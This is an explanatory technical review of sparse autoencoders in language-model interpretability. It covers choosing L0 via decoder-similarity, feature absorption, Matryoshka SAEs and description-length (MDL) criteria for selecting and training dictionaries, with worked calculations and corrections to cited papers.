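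To find the right L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how similar the decoder directions are to one another. Their metric, c_dec, is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = (2 / D(D − 1)) · Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and the sum runs over each pair once. If many latents have absorbed a piece of the same feature, they point in more similar directions, and c_dec rises. In the synthetic data it was lowest at the true L0.

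The metric identifies the right L0 less precisely on real models. For one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, c_dec had a clear minimum, but for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B it was nearly flat over a wide range. In both, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes restricted to a few latents detected known concepts best near that L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the right L0 to be 200 to 250, whereas most of the public SAEs they surveyed, across different models, have an L0 below 100. They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. Researchers must train SAEs at many values of L0 to use it, and a version that adjusts L0 during training needed a lot of tuning on language models.

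There may be no single right L0. Even in the synthetic data, the best L0 depended on the SAE's width. An SAE with only 25 latents for the 50 features did best at an L0 of about 7.6. In Gemma-2-2B, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. The best L0 also depends on the test. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) looked for single latents that detect a token's first letter in Google's SAEs for the same model. These latents worked best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, far below 200. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because they come from different SAEs and probes that combine several latents may favour a higher L0. But someone who relied on one test alone would choose a very different SAE from someone who relied on the other.

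The metric also relies on the true features being nearly perpendicular. If a network represents related concepts with similar directions, the dictionary with the lowest c_dec may not be the correct one. A proof, synthetic data and probing results together make a strong case against a very low L0, but the specific figure of 200 is much less certain.

### Feature absorption

A separate problem arises when one feature implies another, and choosing a better L0 does not solve it. For example, the token "short" always starts with S, so a reader would want both a "starts with S" latent and a "short" latent to fire on it. Chanin and colleagues show that a sparsity penalty favours a different arrangement, which they call feature absorption.

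Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Ignoring everything else, the activation for "sun" is f₁, and for "short" it is f₁ + f₂. Now define a family of SAEs with a number δ between 0 and 1:

- Latent 1 has the value ReLU((f₁ − δf₂) · x) and the decoder direction f₁.
- Latent 2 has the value ReLU(f₂ · x) and the decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

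When δ is 0, this is the arrangement the reader wants. On "sun", the latents have the values 1 and 0 for any δ, and the reconstruction is f₁. On "short", they have the values 1 − δ and 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sparsity penalty on "short" is λ(2 − δ), which falls as δ rises. At δ = 1, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", and the "short" latent also supplies the S direction.

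Fixing the length of the decoder directions doesn't prevent absorption. Latent 2 would then need a value of √2 (about 1.41) at full absorption, still less than the total of 2 without absorption. TopK and BatchTopK have no such penalty, but absorption frees a place among the active latents that the SAE can use to reduce error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a small BatchTopK SAE on synthetic data too. A weaker form appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

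Chanin and colleagues also traced a case in Gemma-2-2B. One latent in layer 3 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of S tokens found, and 1 is perfect). It doesn't fire on "short", but a latent for variants of that word does. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero made the model much less inclined to name S as the first letter. Doing so had no significant effect when they first removed the S component from the latent's direction, which shows that the model used the S information the latent carried.

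Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a general latent divides into narrower ones. In layer 0, the same team found one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for a lower-case l. Someone looking for "starts with L" can easily find both and combine them. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent appears to work until someone tests an exception. This matters for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector, for instance of deceptive behaviour.

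To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues fitted a probe for each first letter and found the latents that best detect it. They then looked at tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of those latents fired. They counted such a token as absorbed if one other latent was partly aligned with the probe and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified tokens that were absorbed.

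Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Rates varied widely between letters and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Using the same method, Bussmann and colleagues report a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40. These rates are probably underestimates, since the measure misses cases where the general latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. Raising L0 reduces absorption but adds false positives. First-letter latents in sparser SAEs miss many of the right tokens but rarely fire on wrong ones, and at higher L0 they fire on more of both.

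First letters are an unusually clear example, but the problem also occurs outside spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent that fires on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name Lily. In a wider SAE, the corresponding latent does not fire on "Lily", because the name has its own latent.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues try to remove the incentive for absorption by changing the loss. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest consists of the first m₁ latents, the next of the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. Each must reconstruct the activation without help from later latents:

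L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α L_aux

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the sum runs over the chosen sizes, and L_aux is the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. In their main experiment, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. BatchTopK keeps the code sparse, so there is no sparsity penalty.

Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" comes in a later one. The smallest dictionary has no latent for "short", so it misses f₂ with or without absorption. But if absorption makes the S latent fire less on "short", the smallest dictionary also loses part of f₁, which adds δ² to its squared error.

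On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and needed an average of one latent per first letter instead of three. They were also better at isolating known concepts and removing spurious correlations. Their scores mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse. Language models could predict when Matryoshka latents fire about as well as they could for BatchTopK latents.

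At the same L0, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance and BatchTopK explained 72%. When Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the network, the two SAEs gave comparable loss, especially at higher L0. Training the Matryoshka SAE with five dictionaries took about 50% longer. It is slightly worse on a sparsity–fidelity plot but does better on nearly every test of its latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, report the same pattern in synthetic data, where Matryoshka latents match the known features best despite poor reconstruction.

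The nested loss protects a general latent only from latents in later groups. If "starts with S" and "short" are both in the last group, the loss treats them as an ordinary SAE's would. The early groups tend to hold the features that reduce error most, which favours common ones, so a general but rare concept could easily end up in the same group as its special cases. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing the group boundaries at random for each batch, which should make this less likely, but fixed boundaries scored slightly better. Researchers also still have to choose L0, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method doesn't guarantee the same features at different sparsity levels, or even in two training runs.

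## Counting the bits an explanation costs

L0 measures how many latents are active, but not how many the dictionary contains. Forty active latents give the same L0 in a dictionary of 1,000 as in a dictionary of a million, although it takes more information to specify which forty are active in the larger one. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose counting that information as well, by treating an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else and measuring how many bits the message takes.

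### Learning as compression

The idea comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 as a general method for choosing among explanations of data. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald illustrates it with three strings of 10,000 zeros and ones. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones and no other pattern, so it compresses somewhat. Any regularity in the data allows a shorter description, so the amount of compression measures how much regularity someone has found.

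An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol of probability p. In the string with more zeros, that is 0.32 bits for a zero (p = 0.8) and 2.32 bits for a one (p = 0.2). The average, called the entropy, is 0.72 bits per symbol, or about 7,200 bits for the whole string. A code can average a fraction of a bit per symbol because it can encode long runs of symbols at once.

To compare explanations, the simplest version of MDL uses a two-part code. The sender first transmits a hypothesis H and then the data D, encoded with the hypothesis's help. The best hypothesis has the lowest total

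L(H) + L(D|H)

where L is a length in bits. Suppose the data are points on a graph and the hypotheses are polynomials. A straight line takes few bits to describe, but the sender must then correct large errors. A polynomial that passes through every point leaves no errors, but it can have as many coefficients as there are points. The shortest total usually lies somewhere in between.

### Sending activations with an SAE

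Suppose a receiver needs a long list of activations, accurate to within some agreed error ε. The sender encodes each activation with an SAE and transmits the latents' values. The receiver also needs the decoder, but the sender has to transmit it only once. The description length (DL) is the total:

DL = bits for the latents + bits for the decoder

Among SAEs with an error below ε, Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description. Fidelity can be measured by either the squared error or the rise in the network's loss.

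Most latents are zero on any one token, so the sender only needs to list the active ones. For each, the sender gives its number in the dictionary and its value. A number between 1 and D takes log₂ D bits, for example 10 bits when D is 1,024. If the sender rounds each value to one of 2ᴮ levels, the value takes B bits. The cost per token is therefore at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this formula to a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value. They compare it with sending the raw activation and with an extremely sparse dictionary that has one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Since log₂ 25,000 is about 14.6, the formula gives:

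| What the sender transmits | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 65 active latents out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| The raw activation | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent out of 50,257¹²⁸ | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The paper's figure of 13,993 bits for the last row is a mistake. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so identifying one text takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The formula adds 7 bits for the value, but the paper multiplies by 7. Ayonrinde and colleagues confirmed the multiplication when a reader asked, and noted that 1,999 bits alone would still exceed 1,405. The ordinary SAE still needs fewer bits, but the sparse dictionary needs about 1.4 times as many rather than ten times.

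The comparison with the raw activation also needs correcting. Seven bits are enough for a latent because its value is never negative. The entries of a raw activation can be negative, so at the same precision each needs an eighth bit for the sign, which raises the activation's total to 6,144 bits.

A larger problem is that the SAE loses 7% of the variance, while the other two methods are supposed to lose nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this is slightly unfair, but this difference probably accounts for most of the gap. If raw activations may also lose 7% of their variance, the theoretical minimum for sending one is 768/2 × log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,470 bits, when the activations are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions. No other distribution with the same total variance needs more. The example therefore doesn't show that sparse latents compress activations fourfold.

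### The price of more latents

This SAE's decoder contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers. In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) used description length to choose dictionaries for image patches. They rounded each number in the dictionary to the nearest multiple of 1/√n, where n is the number of data points. This takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits per number, or 15 bits for a billion tokens, so the whole decoder takes about 290 million bits, or 0.3 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore ignore the decoder when the dataset is large.

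Doubling the dictionary's width adds 0.3 bits per token for the decoder. It also raises log₂ D by one, so the sender needs one more bit to identify each of the 65 active latents, or 65 more bits per token. Nearly all of the penalty for a wider dictionary therefore comes from identifying latents. The penalty is mild, because reaching the same error with 62 active latents instead of 65 would offset it.

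Ignoring the decoder is only safe if the dictionary doesn't grow with the dataset. The lookup table has one latent for every activation it will receive. For a billion tokens, identifying the right latent takes only 30 bits per token, and no value has to be sent. Without the decoder, the lookup table therefore needs far fewer bits than the ordinary SAE. But its decoder has a separate column of 768 numbers for every token, which adds about 11,500 bits per token at 15 bits per number. The full description length correctly rules out the lookup table, but the shortened formula does not. The sparse dictionary in the GPT-2 example needs many bits even without its decoder because it has a latent for every possible text, including the vast majority that would never occur.

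Counting bits can also help decide how much fidelity justifies one more active latent, which a sparsity–fidelity plot doesn't settle. Ramírez and Sapiro send the error instead of setting a tolerance for it, so their description has three parts: the dictionary, the coefficients (which correspond to latent values) and the remaining error. A smaller error takes fewer bits to send. If the error resembles Gaussian noise spread evenly over GPT-2's 768 dimensions, reducing the squared error by a fraction f saves 384 × log₂(1/(1 − f)) bits. One more active latent takes about 21.6 bits to send, so it is worthwhile if it removes at least 3.8% of the remaining squared error. Like squared error itself, this threshold doesn't account for whether the network uses the lost information. A tolerance based on the network's loss does, but someone has to choose that tolerance.

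All these totals depend on the code. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a short description in one code and a very long one in another, so the choice may become arbitrary. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, add that two-part codes are generally not the shortest available, and that the precision of the parameters affects the result. The choice of code hardly matters for the decoder of a fixed dictionary, because even a code twice as long would add less than a bit per token, but it matters much more for the latents.

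### Using how often latents fire

The formula above overestimates the number of bits needed because it encodes the order of the active latents, which carries no information, and uses codes of the same length for rare and common latents.

Ramírez and Sapiro save bits by not encoding the order of the active latents. They first send the number of active latents, which takes about log₂ D bits, and then specify which set of that size is active. With 65 active latents out of 25,000, this takes 662 bits, compared with 950 bits for listing them one by one. Including the 7-bit values, the total for GPT-2's SAE falls from 1,405 to about 1,117 bits per token.

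Ayonrinde and colleagues deal with both problems by using entropy. They round each latent's values into bins, with zero among them, and measure how often each bin occurs. If pᵢ(v) is the share of tokens on which latent i has the rounded value v, the cost per token is

DL = Σᵢ H(pᵢ), where H(pᵢ) = −Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log₂ pᵢ(v)

A latent that fires on one token in 1,000 takes about 10 bits to encode when it fires and almost none when it doesn't, for an average of 0.011 bits per token. If all 25,000 latents fired equally often, encoding which ones are active would take about 652 bits per token. In practice, some fire far more often than others, which lowers the total.

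Entropy also measures the bits needed to encode the latents' values. A latent that is only on or off needs at most one bit, but a latent whose values spread over many bins needs more. Every latent has the same bin width, which Ayonrinde and colleagues set by rounding the values more and more coarsely until the reconstruction or the network's loss gets noticeably worse.

### When splitting saves bits

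Wider dictionaries split features, which is sometimes useful. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention a small dictionary's latent for mathematical terminology, which larger dictionaries divided into topics such as quantifiers and category theory. But Bricken and colleagues found dozens of latents that all represented the letter P in different contexts. Splitting like this uses up latents without adding much to a reader's understanding.

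To show when description length favours splitting, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two yes/no features, A and B, each with its own direction. An SAE can represent them in two ways:

- With two latents, one fires whenever A is present and the other whenever B is present. If both features are present, both latents fire and their directions add up.
- With three latents, one fires for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. The last has the sum of the two directions as its own direction.

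An ordinary encoder can produce the split version. If a and b are 1 when the features are present and 0 otherwise, the three latents are ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a + b − 1). Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly.

The split dictionary always has the lower L0, because it uses one latent instead of two when both features are present. A sparsity penalty therefore favours splitting, however rarely the features occur together. But splitting does not always reduce the number of bits. Suppose each feature is present on 10% of tokens. A yes/no latent that fires with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so two of them take 0.938 bits. If the features are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens. The three split latents then fire with probabilities 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and take 2 × 0.4365 + 0.0808 = 0.954 bits. If the features instead occur together on 8%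 of tokens, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08, and the total is only 0.685 bits.

| Tokens with both features | Dictionary | L0 | Bits with a separate code for each latent | Bits with one joint code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | three latents | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 8% | two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.680 |
| 8% | three latents | 0.12 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

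At these frequencies, the two dictionaries have the same description length when the features occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, a correlation of 0.16. Above that, splitting gives the shorter description. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the rule for adding a combined latent may be stricter in practice, because an SAE of fixed width could instead use that latent for a new feature and lower its error.

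The simpler formula, L0 × (B + log₂ D), would wrongly favor splitting the independent features. In a dictionary of 25,000 latents, the split lowers L0 by 0.01, which saves about 0.15 bits even without counting the bits for values. The extra latent increases D by one, which adds only 0.004 bits. The entropies are needed to detect that the split is wasteful.

The last column of the table shows that the preference comes from coding each latent separately. A joint code instead gives one codeword to each overall situation (neither feature, A alone, B alone, or both). Both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations, with the same frequencies, so an ideal joint code needs the same number of bits for both and would give no reason to choose either one.

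Coding latents separately takes more bits than coding them jointly, and the size of the excess depends on how statistically dependent the latents are. Two latents for independent features have no excess, but splitting them into three makes the latents dependent, because only one of the three can fire at a time. When A and B usually occur together, the two original latents are highly dependent and the split ones are much less so. Among dictionaries that carry the same information, the one that takes the fewest bits is therefore the one whose latents are closest to independent.

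Description length discourages some needless splitting, but it favours splitting when features are strongly correlated, even if they are easy to understand separately. For example, text in French and text about France might occur together often enough that a separate latent for the combination saves bits. To find all the French text, a reader would then have to combine that latent with the one for French alone.

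The example also relies on features that are either present or absent. If their strengths vary independently, a single latent for the two features cannot reproduce both strengths, because it has only one value. Splitting would then increase the error, so the two dictionaries would no longer be equally faithful.

### Understanding each latent alone

Ayonrinde and colleagues give each latent a separate code because they want people to be able to understand each latent separately. They call this property independent additivity. An explanation e has it if

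e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + … + e(z_D)

where z is the whole code and each term on the right explains the value of one latent by itself. The meaning of the plus signs depends on the kind of explanation. Activations add as vectors, while descriptions in words are strung together, so that "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" become "the big blue bouncy ball".

Their main argument is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 312 million pairs, and far more sets of three or more. If the meaning of each latent depended on arbitrary combinations of the others, nobody could learn what the dictionary means. This is also one reason raw neurons are hard to interpret. Independent additivity would also help with experiments, because someone who changes one latent could predict the effect without checking the others.

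Compression alone does not guarantee that each latent can be understood by itself. A powerful nonlinear autoencoder might encode activations in fewer bits than an SAE, but its latents could interact in ways that make each one meaningless on its own. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore exclude arbitrary nonlinear decoders. The ordinary SAE decoder is acceptable because it only adds up the latents' contributions.

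They also write that independent additivity implies that the description length is the sum of the latents' separate lengths. This does not strictly follow, because a receiver could decode a jointly coded message into latent values and then add up their directions as usual. Coding each latent separately is a further assumption, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure the effort of someone who reads latents one at a time.

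A decoder restricted to adding directions may miss something that networks do. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, give the example of "Starbucks", which means more than "star" and "coffee" occurring together. An ordinary SAE can give Starbucks a latent of its own, but that latent does not show how the concept relates to its parts. Their decoder adds terms for products of two or three latents:

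x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z ⊗ z lists the products of all pairs of latent values, and the last term does the same for triples. The matrices A, B and Γ contain a direction for each latent, pair and triple, respectively (B here is not the number of bits), and λ₂ and λ₃ set the strength of the interactions. If "star" and "coffee" are both active, the decoder can add a third direction that neither has alone. The contribution of "star" then depends on whether "coffee" is active, which violates independent additivity.

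Across four language models and three sparsity methods, probes for known concepts in PolySAE's latents had F1 scores about 8% higher on average, with similar reconstruction error. The strengths of the learned interactions had almost no correlation with how often latents fired together (0.06), so they don't seem to merely reflect co-occurrence. This is decent evidence that the extra terms capture something useful, but not that people can still understand the dictionary, because a probe can combine latents whether or not a person can interpret them. Koromilas and colleagues make the interactions share a small number of directions, typically 64, which should reduce how much a reader has to learn. The reader still cannot interpret one latent without considering the others.

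Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) raise the opposite objection in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. They argue that ordinary SAE latents lack this independence too, because splitting and absorption make a latent's meaning depend on which others are active. This seems right, since a linear decoder guarantees only that the latents' directions add, not that their explanations do. In the earlier example, the contributions of the "short" and "starts with S" latents still add exactly, but anyone who reads the S latent alone will wrongly conclude that "short" does not start with S.

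Dooms and colleagues also want to measure the complexity of the latents themselves, not only of their values. In the code that Ayonrinde and colleagues use, the receiver doesn't need the encoder, so the rule that decides when a latent fires adds nothing to the description length. Two latents whose values are equally common therefore have the same description length, even if one has a more convoluted rule. Dooms and colleagues instead use latents that are quadratic functions of the activation. Adding two such functions gives another quadratic function, whose coefficients are the sums of the original coefficients. Researchers can therefore combine and compare latents from their weights alone, which should make it easier to define how complex a latent is.

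Description length also doesn't measure how many words people need to explain a latent. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures how concise an explanation is by the number of bits needed to transmit the latents, but a separate process has to turn the latents into natural language. A latent that takes very few bits to transmit might still need a paragraph to describe.

### Hierarchical codes

Independent additivity allows one kind of dependence, in which latents form trees and a child can be active only if its parent is. Each child has only one path to the root, so Ayonrinde and colleagues think people can easily understand each tree as a unit.

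They use "animal" and "bird" as an example. All birds are animals, so the bird feature never occurs without the animal feature. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two features, a conventional SAE would use one latent for birds and another for all other animals. These never fire together, so L0 is p_A and the cost is

H(p_B) + H(p_A − p_B)

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes/no latent that fires with probability p. This is the arrangement that absorption produces, since the general latent is silent on birds. With a hierarchical code, the sender first says whether there is an animal, and says whether it is a bird only if there is one. The cost is

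H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B|A)

where p_B|A is the share of animals that are birds. The second term is multiplied by p_A because the sender skips that part of the message when there is no animal.

The paper gives the L0 of the hierarchical version as p_A + p_B|A, but it should be p_A + p_B, because the bird latent fires on a share p_A × p_B|A = p_B of all tokens. For instance, if animals appear on 10% of tokens and birds on 4%, then p_B|A is 0.4, and the paper's formula gives an L0 of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.14.

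With these invented frequencies, the possible codes compare as follows:

| Latents | Code | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bird" and "other animal" | separate | 0.10 | 0.570 |
| "animal" and "bird" | separate | 0.14 | 0.711 |
| "animal" and "bird" | hierarchical | 0.14 | 0.566 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues state that the hierarchical code always takes fewer bits than the conventional SAE. This is true for yes/no features, because the hierarchical code is as short as an ideal joint code. But the saving is tiny when the concepts are rare, less than 1% here. More importantly, the hierarchical code removes the disadvantage of using "animal" and "bird" as the features, the arrangement that most readers would prefer. With separate codes, that arrangement clearly takes the most bits of the three. A sparsity penalty would still favour the conventional SAE, which has the lower L0.

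The hierarchical version's small advantage over the conventional SAE could disappear if the latents also had values. That version uses two active latents for each bird instead of one. At 7 bits per value, the second value adds an average of 0.28 bits per token, unless the receiver can predict it from the first.

Such a code needs an SAE with a matching structure. Otherwise, the sender and receiver would have to discover which latents depend on which. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds in this structure by attaching a small SAE to each high-level latent and running it only when that latent is active. For example, a latent for "corgi" can be active only if the latent for "dog" is.

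A hierarchical code can save bits even when the child latent is not a special case of its parent, because the saving depends only on when the latents fire. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a latent that passed the usual test by firing only when its supposed parent did. However, the parent was only weakly active in those cases, and the text had nothing to do with the parent's concept. A hierarchical code would save bits on this pair just as it does on "animal" and "bird".

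## Selecting and training autoencoders by description length

Researchers have used bit counts both to choose among trained dictionaries and to train new ones.

### The simplest factorisation

In early 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team had no satisfactory definition of a feature and did not know how many features to look for in a layer. A dictionary that is too small misses features, and one that is too large splits them. The team's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) suggests solving both problems by defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations".

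A factorisation writes a table of activations as A = SD. Each row of A is one activation, the matching row of S is its sparse code, and the rows of D are the dictionary directions. The team measured simplicity by the total information in S and D. They sorted each matrix's entries into 100 histogram bins and counted −log₂ p bits for each entry, where p is the share of the matrix's entries in the same bin. A wider dictionary has more entries to encode, but a sparser S takes fewer bits because nearly all its entries fall into the bin around zero.

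They tested this on synthetic data by generating sparse vectors with a fixed number of non-zero entries, projecting them randomly into 32 dimensions, and trying to recover the original vectors. They used a classical dictionary-learning algorithm instead of an SAE, ran it with many dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, and plotted squared error against total information. The curve "bounced" at the true number of features, where dictionaries needed the least information for a given error. Dictionaries of that size also matched the true features best, so they could use the bit count to find the right size without knowing the true features.

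Anthropic asked readers to treat this like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. The synthetic data also suited the method because it had a definite number of features. If a language model has features of every frequency down to the extremely rare, each extra latent might save a few bits, and the description length would have no sharp minimum. The team wrote that bounces in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist to be found. Bricken and colleagues, largely the same team, still had no such measure for real activations later that year.

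Researchers in signal processing had already faced the same problem. Ramírez and Sapiro describe a popular way to remove noise from images with a learned dictionary, in which the user has to set the patch width, the dictionary size, the sparsity and three other numbers. A larger dictionary and more active elements always improve the fit, so instead of choosing by fit, Ramírez and Sapiro find the best dictionary for each combination of size and sparsity, then choose the combination with the shortest total description. They report state-of-the-art denoising without hand-set parameters. This is encouraging, but SAE researchers have no equivalent of the clean original that a denoised test image can be compared with.

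### The MDL-SAE procedure

Ayonrinde and colleagues turned this into a procedure for SAEs, and call the SAE it selects an MDL-SAE:

1. Choose a tolerance for the error, measured either by squared error or by the network's loss with the reconstructions in place.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and L0 values that all stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the latents' values more and more coarsely, stopping before the error exceeds the tolerance.
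4. Add up the entropies of the latents' rounded values.
5. Keep the SAE with the lowest total.

One test of the description-length criterion used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The SAEs encoded the images themselves rather than a network's activations, so each decoder direction can be viewed as a picture. All the SAEs had a squared error of about 0.0150. Roughly five bits per non-zero value were enough, because rounding to that precision changed the error by only about 0.0001, as much as the error varied between SAEs.

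Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and the features of the densest SAEs started to resemble principal components. The description length of these narrow SAEs grew in proportion to L0, because most of the bits encoded the latents' values. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned features close to whole digits from the training set, and needed many bits to identify which latents were active. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Selecting for low L0 at equal error would have led to the whole-digit features instead.

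The result matches most people's intuition about the parts of a digit, but it is weak evidence that shorter descriptions are easier to understand. The authors judged the features by looking at a random sample, and a picture of a whole seven is at least as easy to recognise as a stroke. The argument for strokes is that a few can be combined into many digits. The experiment also covers only one dataset at one tolerance.

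For language models, the same paper contains only the GPT-2 calculation described in the previous section. Other researchers have since applied parts of the procedure to language models. Cho, Yang and colleagues trained autoencoders with an entropy penalty, and Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose rounded latent values to a single bit. Neither experiment compares the number of bits across dictionary widths at a fixed error, so neither shows whether description length has a clear minimum for a language model's activations, or whether the latents at that minimum would be equivalent to strokes.

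### Putting entropy in the loss

Because selection requires training many SAEs, Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding entropy to the training loss instead. But entropy depends on how many values fall into each bin. A tiny change to a weight usually moves no value into another bin, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Entropy is also a property of the whole dataset, whereas squared error and the L1 penalty can be calculated for one token at a time. Training therefore has to estimate entropy from small batches. A latent that fires on one token in 1,000 will be absent from about 60% of 512-token batches. The joint entropy of all the latents is even harder to estimate, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of latents.

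Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, simplify the problem by allowing each latent only the values 0 and 1. The latent is 1 if its pre-activation is at least zero. The entropy then depends only on how often each latent fires. Their loss is

L = reconstruction error + α_e Σ H(pᵢ) + α_c Σ |cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)|

where pᵢ is the share of the batch on which latent i fires, H(pᵢ) is its entropy, and the last sum covers all pairs of different latents. (The paper's formula for entropy includes only −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. That gives a latent that fires half the time 0.5 bits instead of 1, which doesn't fit the paper's own test results, so the printed formula is probably incomplete.)

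Switching from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient either. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which keeps the step when computing the output but uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when computing the gradient. The slope is 0.25 at a pre-activation of zero and 0.007 at 5, so the gradient mostly affects latents that are close to switching.

The covariance penalty brings the sum of the separate entropies closer to the joint entropy by reducing dependence between pairs of latents, but it can miss dependence among three or more. Suppose two latents each fire half the time, independently of each other, and a third fires when exactly one of them does. Every pair is independent, so the penalty is zero. Each latent has 1 bit of entropy, so the separate entropies total 3 bits, but the joint entropy is only 2 bits because the first two latents determine the third.

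Cho and colleagues tested the method on vectors made from r perpendicular directions, each switched on or off at random, so the true entropy was r bits. The estimates came close to r for autoencoders of several widths, but were clearly too high without the two penalties. The penalties made this difference despite having very little weight. With the default α_e of 10⁻⁷, an entropy of 1,000 bits adds only 0.0001 to the loss, compared with a reconstruction error of about 0.001 to 0.01 late in training.

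The results on language models are less clear. The table compares the binary autoencoder with a TopK SAE of the same width on four layers of Llama-3.2-1B and one layer of Llama-3.2-3B. A latent counts as active if it is among the most prominent on more than eight tokens. The label score is the share of new examples that GPT-4.1-mini judged to fit the latent's label.

| Layer | Active latents, TopK | Active latents, binary | Label score, TopK | Label score, binary | Reconstruction loss, TopK | Reconstruction loss, binary |
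|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 3,531 | 3,012 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 3,179 | 4,675 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 3,417 | 5,464 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 2,702 | 6,120 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 3,234 | 9,308 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The binary autoencoder has more active latents in four of the five layers, but lower label scores and a higher loss in all five. Cho and colleagues argue that its average score is lower because it also finds complex features that are hard to put into words, and that it scores best once some low-scoring latents are removed. The second claim is not convincing, because removing low scores raises any average. Better evidence for the binary autoencoder is that it has more latents scoring above zero in the same four layers.

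However, many of the additional latents may represent different strengths of the same feature, because a single on/off latent cannot show how strongly a feature is present. In a variant for layer 11, Cho and colleagues combined groups of four bits into one number, which gives each decoder direction 16 possible strengths. The loss fell from 0.011 to 0.0066, slightly below that of TopK, but the number of active latents fell from 5,464 to 2,841, fewer than for TopK.

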